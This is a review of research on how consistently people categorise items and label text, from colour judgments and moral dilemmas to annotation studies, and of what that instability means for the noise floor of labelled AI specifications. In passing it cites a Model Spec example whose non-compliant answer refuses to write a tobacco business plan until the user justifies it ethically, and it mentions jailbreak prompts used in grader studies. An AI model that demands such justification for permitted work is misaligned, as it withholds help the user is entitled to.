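### Feedback can reverse the effect

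In other research, people have become less likely to report something when it is rare. Airport screeners and radiologists, for example, miss a larger share of weapons and tumours when these seldom appear. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the findings differ depending on whether people learn the correct answer.

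Lyu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 51 of them. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of dots from the bluer half fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Without feedback, people called more colours blue once blue dots were rare, as in the earlier experiments. With feedback, they called fewer colours blue. Lyu and colleagues had registered their plan for this experiment in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose an analysis to suit the result.

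In a second experiment, 48 people classified shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy. Those who began without feedback showed the same reversal. Those who began with feedback showed no widening after it stopped, apparently because they kept the standard they had just learned. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners reported fewer matches when matches were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, the examiners' standard did not move in either direction. So people do not always widen a category when they receive no feedback.

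Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, a person may notice that she is saying "blue" less often, suspect that she has become too strict, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are now dots she wrongly called blue, so she says it less.

Narrowing the category can be sensible if there is a correct answer. When both halves of the colour range are equally common, a dot that looks exactly intermediate is equally likely to come from either half. When only 10% of dots come from the bluer half, the chance that this dot does is also 10%, so "not blue" is the better guess. But the feedback in these experiments depended on a midpoint the researchers chose. A vague word has no correct midpoint, so feedback teaches people someone else's boundary rather than correcting an error about the word.

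### Relative position or accumulated contrast

One explanation for the widening is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. According to this theory, a person judges an item by its position between the lowest and highest items she has seen, and by its rank among all of them. If most dots are purple, a dot midway between purple and blue ranks above nearly all the others in blueness and so seems bluer.

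The table shows an example on a scale from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), with dots spread evenly within each half. The person weights position and rank equally, and says "blue" when the average of the two is above 50.

| Dot's actual position | Judged value when half are from the bluer half | Judged value when 6% are |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 36 |
| 35 | 35 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 72 |

The participant's boundary for calling a dot blue moves from 50 to about 35. The share of dots from the bluer half of the range falls from 50% to 6%, but she still calls 35% of the dots blue, down from 50%. Levari and colleagues warn that people may similarly fail to notice that a social harm is becoming rarer if they begin to count milder cases.

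The effect might instead be the sum of many small contrasts. Each dot may pull the boundary slightly towards itself. When purple and blue dots are equally common, these pulls cancel out over time. When most dots are purple, most pulls are towards purple, and the person calls more of the middle colours blue. If the boundary moves a fifth of the way from 50 towards the previous dot, it will average about 46 when 6% of dots are from the bluer half. On this view, the contrast that already affects individual answers also explains the shift when blue dots become rare, without a separate process.

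Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite later work by Levari that supports range-frequency theory. When he extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. Accumulated contrast would not easily explain this if the rare dots were still only 6% of the total, because raising their average position from 75 to 100 would raise the average of all dots only from 28 to 29.5 and hardly move the boundary.

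Other evidence does not favour either explanation. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that two experiments replicated the colour result, and that both range-frequency theory and a model of shifting boundaries could predict its size and timing. In a further task, people rated how similar colours were without naming them, and their ratings also depended on how common each colour was. The effect may therefore not come entirely from how people choose between answers.

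*New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes research by Sean Devine and colleagues at McGill University, which found that the prevalence of thin bodies can change what people consider a normal weight for women. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect seems to occur for women's bodies but not men's. If only the mix of items mattered, judgments of both should change. They suggest that existing social expectations may strengthen or weaken the effect.

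Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network that carries information forward from earlier items. When one category was rare, the network narrowed it, missing 39% of its items but almost none in the common category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the widening seen in people. However, the network learned from correct labels, so its training resembled the feedback condition in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where people also reported the rare category less often. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who never learn whether they were right.

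### Effects that random order cancels

Putting the items in random order removes some of these influences on average. For example, a labeller might score messages for harm from 0 to 100 and call a message harmful if its score is above her boundary. The boundary is normally 50, but it moves a fifth of the way towards the score of the message she has just read. Mild messages score 20 and severe ones score 80.

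| Batch | Boundary after a mild message | Boundary after a severe message | Average boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% mild, 50% severe | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| 90% mild, 10% severe | 44 | 56 | 45 |

In the balanced batch, the labeller calls a borderline message with a score of 47 harmful after a mild message and harmless after a severe one. Over many random orders, these two effects cancel, and her boundary averages 50. In the batch with few severe messages, most messages follow a mild one in every order. Shuffling changes which message comes before the borderline one but not the mix, so her boundary still averages about 45.

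Retesting the labeller on the same batch would not reveal the shift. If she sees the balanced batch again in a new random order, she has a 50% chance of changing her answer about the borderline message. In the other batch, she calls it harmful 90% of the time, so the chance of a change is only 18%. She looks more consistent there, even though the mix has moved her boundary further from its usual place. To detect the shift, a researcher would have to put the same message into batches with different shares of harmful messages.

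The frequency effect matters most when someone compares batches. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write fewer harmful replies, then asks people to label a batch of replies from before the training and another from after it, without giving them feedback. If they respond as the Harvard students did, they will judge borderline replies more strictly in the second batch. The labels will understate the improvement, even if the developer shuffles each batch thoroughly.

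## How stable moral judgments and annotators' labels are

The retests described so far mostly concerned furniture, fish and colours. A labelled specification contains other kinds of judgments, such as whether an action is wrong, whether a message is offensive, or which of two answers is better. People might be more consistent about these because they care more about right and wrong than about what counts as furniture, or less consistent because there are more features to weigh. In the studies below, people changed between about one in seven and one in four of their answers to difficult cases.

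### Moral dilemmas a week apart

People expect moral judgments to be more stable than tastes. If someone says on Monday that a doctor may lie to a dying patient and on Tuesday that he may not, people will ask what changed her mind, but she wouldn't have to explain switching from tea to coffee. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether moral judgments are that stable, using sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by causing the death of another. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

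In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 288 participants, nearly all British, rated the sacrifice in six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant "neither". They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, and between 8% and 20% of them switched from approving the sacrifice to rejecting it, or the reverse. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a change of order cannot explain the changed answers.

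| Change between the two sessions | Average share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any change of rating | 49% |
| From one side of the midpoint to the other | 14% |
| From one side to the midpoint | 6% |
| From the midpoint to one side | 5% |

If "neither" counts as a third answer, about a quarter of the answers changed. The outright reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not small adjustments around the midpoint.

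People seem to be no steadier about ordinary moral questions than about dilemmas like these, even though the dilemmas are difficult by design. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that verdicts on dilemmas and answers to two questionnaires about morality were similarly stable on each of three measures.

### Reconsideration or noise

A changed moral answer may be an improvement. If a person thinks about the trolley problem for a week and concludes that she was wrong, a specification should follow her new view. This does not apply when she merely wavers, because she has not reached a new view.

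A third session, again about a week later, helped to separate the two. Someone who has changed her mind for a reason should usually keep her new answer. But among the 241 people who completed all three sessions, the odds of reversing an answer in the third session were about five times as high for those who had already reversed it in the second.

We would expect this if people waver over some dilemmas and have settled opinions about others. If 28% of the answers are coin tosses and the rest never change, 14% of all answers will change between any two sessions. The answers that change the first time are all coin tosses, so half of them will change again the next time. Only about 8% of the answers that stayed the same the first time will change the next time.

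The participants also reported whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Almost half had, but only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma as a result. These participants accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Reconsideration may explain a smaller share than that, because someone can change her mind about one dilemma and waver over another. It may also explain a larger share, because people can reconsider without remembering it later.

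People who scored higher on questionnaires about open-mindedness and reflective thinking were not consistently more likely to reverse their answers, as one score was associated with slightly more reversals and another with slightly fewer. A minority of the reversals, perhaps a fifth, therefore seem to come from people reconsidering their answers.

### Choosing between the same two patients

In ten sessions over two weeks, Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. To make these six pairs harder to recognise, the researchers randomly switched which patient was on the left and changed the order of the patients' features.

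In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no elderly dependants, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched her most frequent choice. In the larger of their two studies, this averaged more than 99% for three easy pairs and 86%, 86% and 88% for three hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler descriptions, stability on the three pairs meant to be hard was between 90% and 95%. But participants largely agreed about two of those three pairs, so those two were not very hard.

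These figures differ from reclassification rates, which measure how often a person's answers in two sessions disagree. A person who chooses the first patient in eight of ten sessions is 80% stable, but her answers in two different sessions picked at random will disagree 36% of the time. Allowing for differences between participants, the reclassification rate for the three hard pairs in the larger study works out to about one in five.

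On these pairs, two people's answers would differ between 40% and 50% of the time. By the reasoning used earlier for everyday categories, roughly two fifths of this disagreement is unstable. The participants had stable differences about who deserves a kidney, but a good part of what looked like moral disagreement would also have appeared between two sessions with the same person.

The people in these samples may judge more consistently than people in general. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 of 30 in one study and 52 of 82 in the other. People who drop out of a repetitive task may also be less careful while they are doing it.

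### Why participants changed their choice of patient

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for example, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair described above). Koriat and Sorka found the same delay when their students gave their rarer answers about everyday categories.

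Boerstler and colleagues suspected that people answer inconsistently when the decision is close. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature from her choices, and used these weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, participants answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (correlation 0.43), as the threshold model predicts.

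However, part of the correlation comes from how the estimates were made. They drew on all of a participant's answers, and a fifth of the answers in the larger study concerned the repeated pairs. If a participant keeps alternating between two patients, her estimated scores for them will therefore tend to be similar, whatever made her alternate.

The researchers also asked whether people's priorities changed between sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

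| Models compared (larger study) | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people | 73% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 89% |

The simulated person never wavers, but she scores 89% rather than 100% because one session gives too little information to recover her rule exactly. Someone with fixed priorities who wavers over close decisions would score below 89%. The gap between 80% and 89% therefore does not show that people change how they decide, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they do.

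The table also overstates how similar people are. To compare them, the researchers trained each model on all of a participant's sessions, which gave it up to ten times as much data as a model of one session. More data makes the models more accurate and should raise their agreement, so the figure for different people would probably be lower than 73% with equal amounts of data.

Some participants may have had no preference between the patients in a hard pair. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, an indifferent person can choose one patient today and the other tomorrow without changing her strategy. A developer who records only one of these choices will give the AI system a preference that the person doesn't have. Leaving out such pairs would lose useful information, because close decisions reveal the most about where her preference switches from one patient to the other.

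Many developers train language models on choices of the same form, in which a labeller reads two replies and picks the better one. If labellers behave like the kidney participants, they will be nearly perfectly consistent when one reply is much better and will sometimes change their choice when the replies are close in quality. The rate of one in five may not apply to labellers, because a reply can run to several paragraphs, while each patient was described by five facts.

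### Text labels two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues gave online workers in the United States 50 texts for each of four tasks, then gave them the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen of the 30 workers who began completed both rounds.

In the offence task, annotators decided whether a text was offensive. In the sentiment task, they marked a text as positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they judged whether an expression referred to anything, as "it" does in "it bit me" but not in "it is raining".

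| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Annotators did not repeat their own labels more often on offence and sentiment than on the two linguistic tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected them to, because people may hold lasting personal views on offence and sentiment. The number of labels fits the order in the table better than the type of task does, since the two tasks with three labels had the lowest self-agreement. With only four tasks, this could be a coincidence.

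The least consistent annotator repeated 67.5% of her labels and the most consistent repeated 81.5%, so the low average was not caused by a few careless people. All of them might have been a little careless, though, and the researchers acknowledge that inattention could explain some of the changes. The lists did not include a separate set of clear cases, which could have been used to estimate how often annotators made careless mistakes.

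Overall, annotators changed 25.8% of their own labels and disagreed with each other on 33.3%. The unstable share of their disagreement is therefore about 77%, compared with roughly half for everyday categories. Entailment had the lowest share, at 66%. Most of the disagreement would have appeared if one person had labelled everything twice, but a researcher who compared only different annotators might have attributed it to their backgrounds or values.

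The researchers used only texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the figure of about 26% does not apply to whole datasets. If a fifth of the texts in a dataset were as contentious as these, and annotators changed 2% of their labels on the rest, they would change about 7% of their labels overall.

An earlier study of hate speech gave a very similar result. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), annotators labelled texts twice over a comparable period and repeated 74.5% of their labels. The researchers also compared English and German, because people may find offensive phrases weaker in a second language. They expected labels to be less stable when the language changed, but did not find this.

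Labelling hate speech and offensive language is similar to labelling for safety under many specifications, since the labeller has to decide whether a text crosses a threshold. The two studies suggest that labellers may often judge a contentious text differently when they see it again. They do not establish how often this happens with safety labels in general, because different texts or more detailed instructions could change the rate considerably.

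Most dataset builders do not check whether annotators give the same item the same label on different occasions. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 publications that reported self-agreement, less than 0.07% of the archive they searched. More than half of these dealt with machine translation, and only one dealt with abusive language. The percentage exaggerates the neglect because many publications in the archive involve no labelling, but 56 is still very few for a field that depends so heavily on human labels.

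### Can self-agreement show why people disagree?

Annotators may disagree about a text because they have different settled opinions or because none of them has a settled opinion. In the first case, a developer has to decide whose opinion the specification should follow, but in the second there may be no opinion to follow. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed distinguishing these cases by combining two measures: how often annotators agree with each other, and how consistently each annotator labels the same text on different occasions.

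| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat their own labels | Subjective: different but settled views | Straightforward |
| They change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult, or careless work | Systematic errors, or a shared change in values |

In Abercrombie and colleagues' data, 40% of the texts counted as straightforward, 36.5% as ambiguous and 14.5% as subjective. In the remaining 9%, annotators agreed with each other but often changed their own labels. The researchers had expected almost no texts of this kind. Annotators who keep changing their labels at random will also disagree with each other, so high agreement requires something that changes all their labels in the same way. The researchers mention public movements such as #MeToo, which may change many people's views over a longer period.

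To test the scheme, two researchers read the texts and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments had no significant relation to the measured agreement. The scheme may be wrong, but the two researchers also had limited agreement with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Even a correct scheme would probably have failed a test against such unreliable judgments.

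The small number of annotators was another weakness. If people repeat their label for a certain text 74% of the time, the repeat rate measured among 16 annotators will fall between about 63% and 85% roughly two-thirds of the time. Many texts could therefore be in the wrong cell by chance. A larger retest might still support the scheme, but for now a developer cannot rely on it to sort individual texts.

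### How the previous item affects a label

Contrast and assimilation, which psychologists found with tones and colours, may also affect text labels. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for both in existing datasets. They predicted each label from the expert label for the same item and the worker's previous label, allowing for how often each worker said yes in general.

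Two of the tasks had two possible labels. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events happened first. The table shows the results for workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time. The last column converts the coefficients into probabilities for an item that would otherwise get each label half the time.

| Task | Coefficient for the previous label | Chance of repeating the previous label |
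|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.17 | 48% |
| Order of events | −0.57 | 43% |

Workers tended to give an item a different label from the one they gave the previous item, only slightly in the entailment task but noticeably in the other task. Either a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy could produce this. The analysis did not include a measure of the previous item's strength, which would distinguish the two explanations.

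In a third dataset, workers rated on a 100-point scale how well a translation conveyed the original meaning. They gave slightly higher scores after high scores, a pattern called assimilation. This matches the difference between sorting tones and identifying them. Assimilation among reliable workers shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had learned how to use the scale.

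Mathur and colleagues estimate that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. But the overall coefficient for reliable workers, 0.03, implies a gap of about 0.07. The data contained only 12 fixed sequences of 100 items, so good translations may have followed other good ones slightly too often by chance. The 0.18 estimate probably reflects both this coincidence and a real effect.

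Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items affect their labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) includes a comment from an annotator who was scoring texts for a second time. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The comment describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression, and the paper reports no controlled test.

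### Position in the batch and order of the questions

A label may also depend on how many items the annotator has already labelled. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people. Each person judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

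Fatigue, boredom or changing standards could explain the decline, and the data do not show which. The researchers tested five versions of the questionnaire, each with two labels. Of the ten resulting trends, five were statistically significant declines and none was a significant increase.

The main weakness is that everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. Comparing early and late positions therefore also means comparing different tweets. If the chance of a hate-speech label varied from tweet to tweet with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, randomly placing 3,000 tweets would typically produce a difference of nearly 2 points between the first and last positions, even if order had no effect. The observed difference of 2.8 points is not much larger. Beck and colleagues themselves warn that failed randomisation could have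 caused the trend.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers each scored the same five items. The researchers used all 120 possible orders, so every item appeared equally often in every position. The two worst items scored lower when they came later, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers may have avoided extreme scores at the beginning in case more extreme items followed. If labellers of harmful messages do the same, a severe message will seem less severe at the start of a batch than at the end.

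The order of questions about a single item can matter more than the order of items. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports earlier results for tweets that annotators judged for both hate speech and offensive language on separate screens. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but only 39.3% when it came second. An annotator who has already called a tweet offensive may feel she has recorded what is wrong with it. A developer who changes the question order between rounds of labelling could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the texts or in the annotators' standards.

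### When agreement between annotators falls over time

Long labelling projects are another way to study the effect of time, but most record whether annotators agree with each other, not whether they agree with their own earlier labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Each annotator labelled every tweet once, and the software recorded when.

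| Time between the first and last label for a tweet | Tweets | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

With five possible labels, the version of kappa used here corresponds to about 98% agreement in the top row and 72% in the bottom row. Nobody labelled the same tweet twice, so the figures do not show whether any annotator became less consistent with herself, and they are not evidence that people's standards drift within days.

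Random variation within each annotator would not produce the pattern either. If three people's judgments vary independently, they will disagree equally often whether they label a tweet in the same minute or a month apart. The time between their labels affects how often they disagree only if something influences them all at one time, such as the day's news, or if their standards gradually move apart.

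Fatigue could also explain why agreement fell as the gaps between batches grew. The annotators labelled the early batches close together and the later ones further apart, as coursework and tests took up more of their time. In the later batches, two of them gave longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that annotators worked faster as the project went on, but the drop in agreement did not coincide with the increase in speed.

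The near-perfect agreement in the top row may be partly due to the annotators talking to each other. The three of them labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they were working through the list almost in step. Abdulmumin and colleagues report, however, that the annotators worked independently and could not see each other's labels in the software. Giving the same three people a sample of early tweets again at the end of the project would show how much each person's standards had changed.

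## The noise floor for a labelled specification

The noise floor is the lowest error rate that any classifier can expect when a developer scores it against one fresh label per message from the same person. Even a classifier that always gives the labeller's most frequent verdict on whether a message is "harmful" will score below 100% on a new set of test messages, because she will happen to give her less usual answer on some borderline ones.

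### How human verdicts enter a specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document that describes how its language models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models towards this behaviour and evaluates them against it. Besides rules, the document contains short examples, which usually pair a compliant answer with a non-compliant one. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. In the compliant answer, the model writes the plan, and in the non-compliant one, it insists that the user first justify the business ethically.

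OpenAI limits the number of these examples and often places them near an important decision boundary, where a person is most likely to change her answer. But a broad group of staff approves the document, so a published example does not depend on one person's verdict on one day.

The tests also include human verdicts. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts, each with a short rubric that explains what counts as compliant. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Only an answer with one haiku complies. The grader, a language model, reads the spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

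OpenAI's researchers check the rubrics by writing hypothetical answers, which people label as compliant or non-compliant. If the rubric-based grade differs from the human label, reviewers decide whether the rubric, the grader or the label was wrong. If one person labels each answer once, some grades will differ from the labels even when the rubrics and the grader are perfect.

The models released since GPT-5 complied with the spec in 82% to 89% of cases. We can't subtract a human noise floor from these figures, because the grader produced them. The floor applies where human labels are the standard, as when OpenAI checks its rubrics.

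### The best verdict on a single item

Suppose a labeller calls a certain message harmful with probability p each time she sees it. A system that always answers "harmful" misses her next label with probability 1 − p, and a system that always answers "harmless" misses it with probability p. The better of the two misses it with probability

min(p, 1 − p),

which means the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of this value over all the test items is the noise floor.

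| Chance that she says "harmful" (p) | Best fixed verdict misses her next label | Her own two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The system can't improve its score by varying its answers as the labeller does. If it said "harmful" at random 80% of the time, it would miss 32% of her labels on the third item, compared with 20% if it always said "harmful". Copying one of her earlier labels would be just as bad. A good system can therefore agree with a labeller more often than she agrees with her own earlier labels.

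Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity the Bayes error. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out that even a classifier that matches every original label will mispredict a new label 20% of the time on an item like the third one.

### From the reclassification rate to the floor

Developers rarely know p for each item, but a retest gives them the average reclassification rate, f. Let e be the chance that the best verdict misses a label for an item. The labeller then changes her answer about that item with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is the same for every item, solving f = 2e(1 − e) gives

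floor = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2.

No other distribution with the same f has a lower floor, because the rate of changed answers rises more slowly as e grows. It rises by 18 percentage points when e goes from 0 to 10%, but by only 2 points when e goes from 40% to 50%. The same number of changed answers therefore means more misses if the instability is concentrated in a few items.

For a given f, the floor is highest when every item either always gets the same label or is evenly split. On an evenly split item, the best verdict misses half of the fresh labels, and the labeller changes half of her answers. On an item that always gets the same label, both rates are zero. The two rates are therefore equal on every item, so the floor equals f. Because e is never more than one half, 2e(1 − e) is at least e for every item, so the floor can't be higher than f.

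| Reclassification rate (f) | Floor if all items are equally unstable | Floor if items are certain or evenly split | Best score a perfect system can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.4% | 12% | 88% to 93.6% |
| 25% | 14.6% | 25% | 75% to 85.4% |

The upper row uses the rate for the Princeton students who classified everyday items. The lower row uses roughly the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues found for contentious texts. Two of their four tasks had three possible labels. With three labels, the upper limit is still f, and the lower limit falls from 14.6% to 14.0%.

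The lower limit follows from a result about the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in a labelled collection. If the collection is large enough, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one. The rule then errs whenever two independent labels for the same item differ, so its error rate is f. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions on the data, this error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. Devroye showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) that the conditions are unnecessary. Solving f ≤ 2R(1 − R) for R gives the lower limit in the table.

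Real lists fall between the two extremes. The Princeton students mostly changed their answers about borderline items, so the floor for their list must be above 6.4%. Asking people about each item four times would narrow the range of possible floors. With f at 12%, about 2% of the items would get each answer twice if all were equally unstable, compared with 9% if 24% of the items were evenly split and the rest certain.

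Estimating the floor from the share of answers that each item received can give too low a value when there are only two sessions. Items with matching answers count as 0 and items with different answers count as one half, so the average is f/2. For the Princeton students, that would be 6%, which is below the lowest possible value for the floor. Ishida and colleagues prove that such estimates are generally biased, and that the bias disappears as the number of labels per item grows. Their main test used about 50 labels per image.

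### When the assumptions fail

These limits assume that the labeller's second answer is independent of her first and that p stays the same. Memory breaks the first assumption. Suppose she would change 18% of her answers if she had forgotten them all, but she remembers and repeats a third of them. She then changes only 12% on the retest, which suggests a floor between 6.4% and 12%. For labels she gives without remembering an earlier answer, the floor is between 10% and 18%.

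Item order can hide instability in the same way. If a labeller sees the same order in both sessions, each message follows the same message both times, so any contrast effect repeats.

Order effects can also let a system achieve an error rate below the noise floor. Suppose a labeller calls a borderline message harmful 90% of the time after a mild message and 10% of the time after a severe one, and that both orders are equally common. A system that sees only the borderline message will mispredict half of her labels. If it also sees the previous message, it will mispredict only 10%, but it will have learned a contrast effect that nobody wants in the specification.

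The probability p can also change. If harmful messages become rare, a labeller may begin to call the same message harmful 70% of the time instead of 40%. "Harmless" was the best verdict before the change, but it will disagree with 70% of her later labels, while "harmful" would disagree with only 30%. Even a system that learned her earlier labels perfectly will then do worse than the floor.

If she is stricter on some days than others, the average floor stays the same, but a single test may give a misleading result. In the earlier example of strict and lenient days, a system that calls all 100 borderline messages harmful will disagree with about 30 of her labels on a strict day and about 70 on a lenient one.

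### Rare violations

When violations are rare, even a small rate of mistaken labels can make most of the reported violations false. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 10 real violations. A labeller recognises all 10, but she also marks 1% of the other 9,990 as violations. She reports about 110 violations, and about 100 of them are false.

A perfect detector would flag only the 10 real violations. It would agree with her on 99% of the conversations but would seem to have found only 9% of the violations. A model that never violated the specification would still appear to have violated it about 100 times.

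The false labels also make it hard to compare two models. If one has 10 real violations and the other has 20, the labeller will report about 110 for the first and 120 for the second. The number of false labels for each model varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 14. One test of this size would usually not be enough to show that the second model has twice as many violations. You couldn't detect the problem from the labeller's overall consistency either, because she would repeat about 98% of her labels if her mistakes were independent.

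Language models that grade other models' answers can also differ most on rare verdicts. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compares eight graders that read the same two collections of 900 answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The share of answers that graders labelled as non-refusals varied by 23 percentage points in one collection and 18 in the other. The share they labelled as compliant, a much rarer verdict, varied by a factor of about 25 in one and 22 in the other. The second factor leaves out a grader that found no compliant answers. These ratios stayed the same when the researchers used only one reading from each grader, so the graders probably had different thresholds.

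### Searching for borderline cases

Developers often seek out difficult cases instead of testing a random sample, which raises the noise floor. The table assumes that the best verdict disagrees with 1% of labels on clear items and 50% on evenly split items.

| Share of test items that are evenly split | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

A search can push a test towards the bottom row without anyone intending it. If a developer rewrites a message in small steps to find the version at which the labeller changes her answer, the search will close in on the version she calls harmful half the time.

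A collection of a system's apparent failures may look like a list of its weaknesses even when it has none. If the system already gives the best verdict on every item, it appears to fail only when the labeller gives her less usual answer. If she is equally likely to give either answer on these items, about half of the failures would disappear with a fresh label.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) carried out a large search of this kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve costs. The researchers collected answers from twelve language models and picked out the requests on which the models differed most. Three of the twelve, Claude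 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged by majority vote whether the answers of the five OpenAI models, including o3, complied with the Model Spec.

| Requests | At least one of the five answers failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| The twelve models disagreed strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| The OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all fail, the spec is probably at fault. They found requests on which it seems to contradict itself. For example, under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but should also withhold information that could be dangerous.

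However, a search for disagreement also finds cases where the graders' own verdicts are doubtful. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% of requests when a majority of graders had to object, and for 49.4% when one objection was enough. If the violations were clear, the rate would not depend so heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts.

### Is the floor a constant?

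A word such as "harmful" has no single noise floor, because the floor depends on the test items. The participant described earlier, who gives her usual answer 99% of the time on clear items and 80% on borderline ones, has a floor of 4.8% when 20% of the items are borderline and 16.2% when 80% are. Developers therefore need to estimate the floor for the test they are using and cannot take it from another study.

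The estimated floor also depends on how people produce the labels. Ishida and colleagues tested an image classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its error rate against the original labels was lower than the floor they had estimated, which should be impossible. They had based the estimate on new labels from people who saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories. For the original labels, people had only removed wrongly labelled images. When they scored the classifier against the new labels, its error rate was equal to the floor or slightly higher. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) also warns that estimates based directly on people's labels can be unreasonably high.

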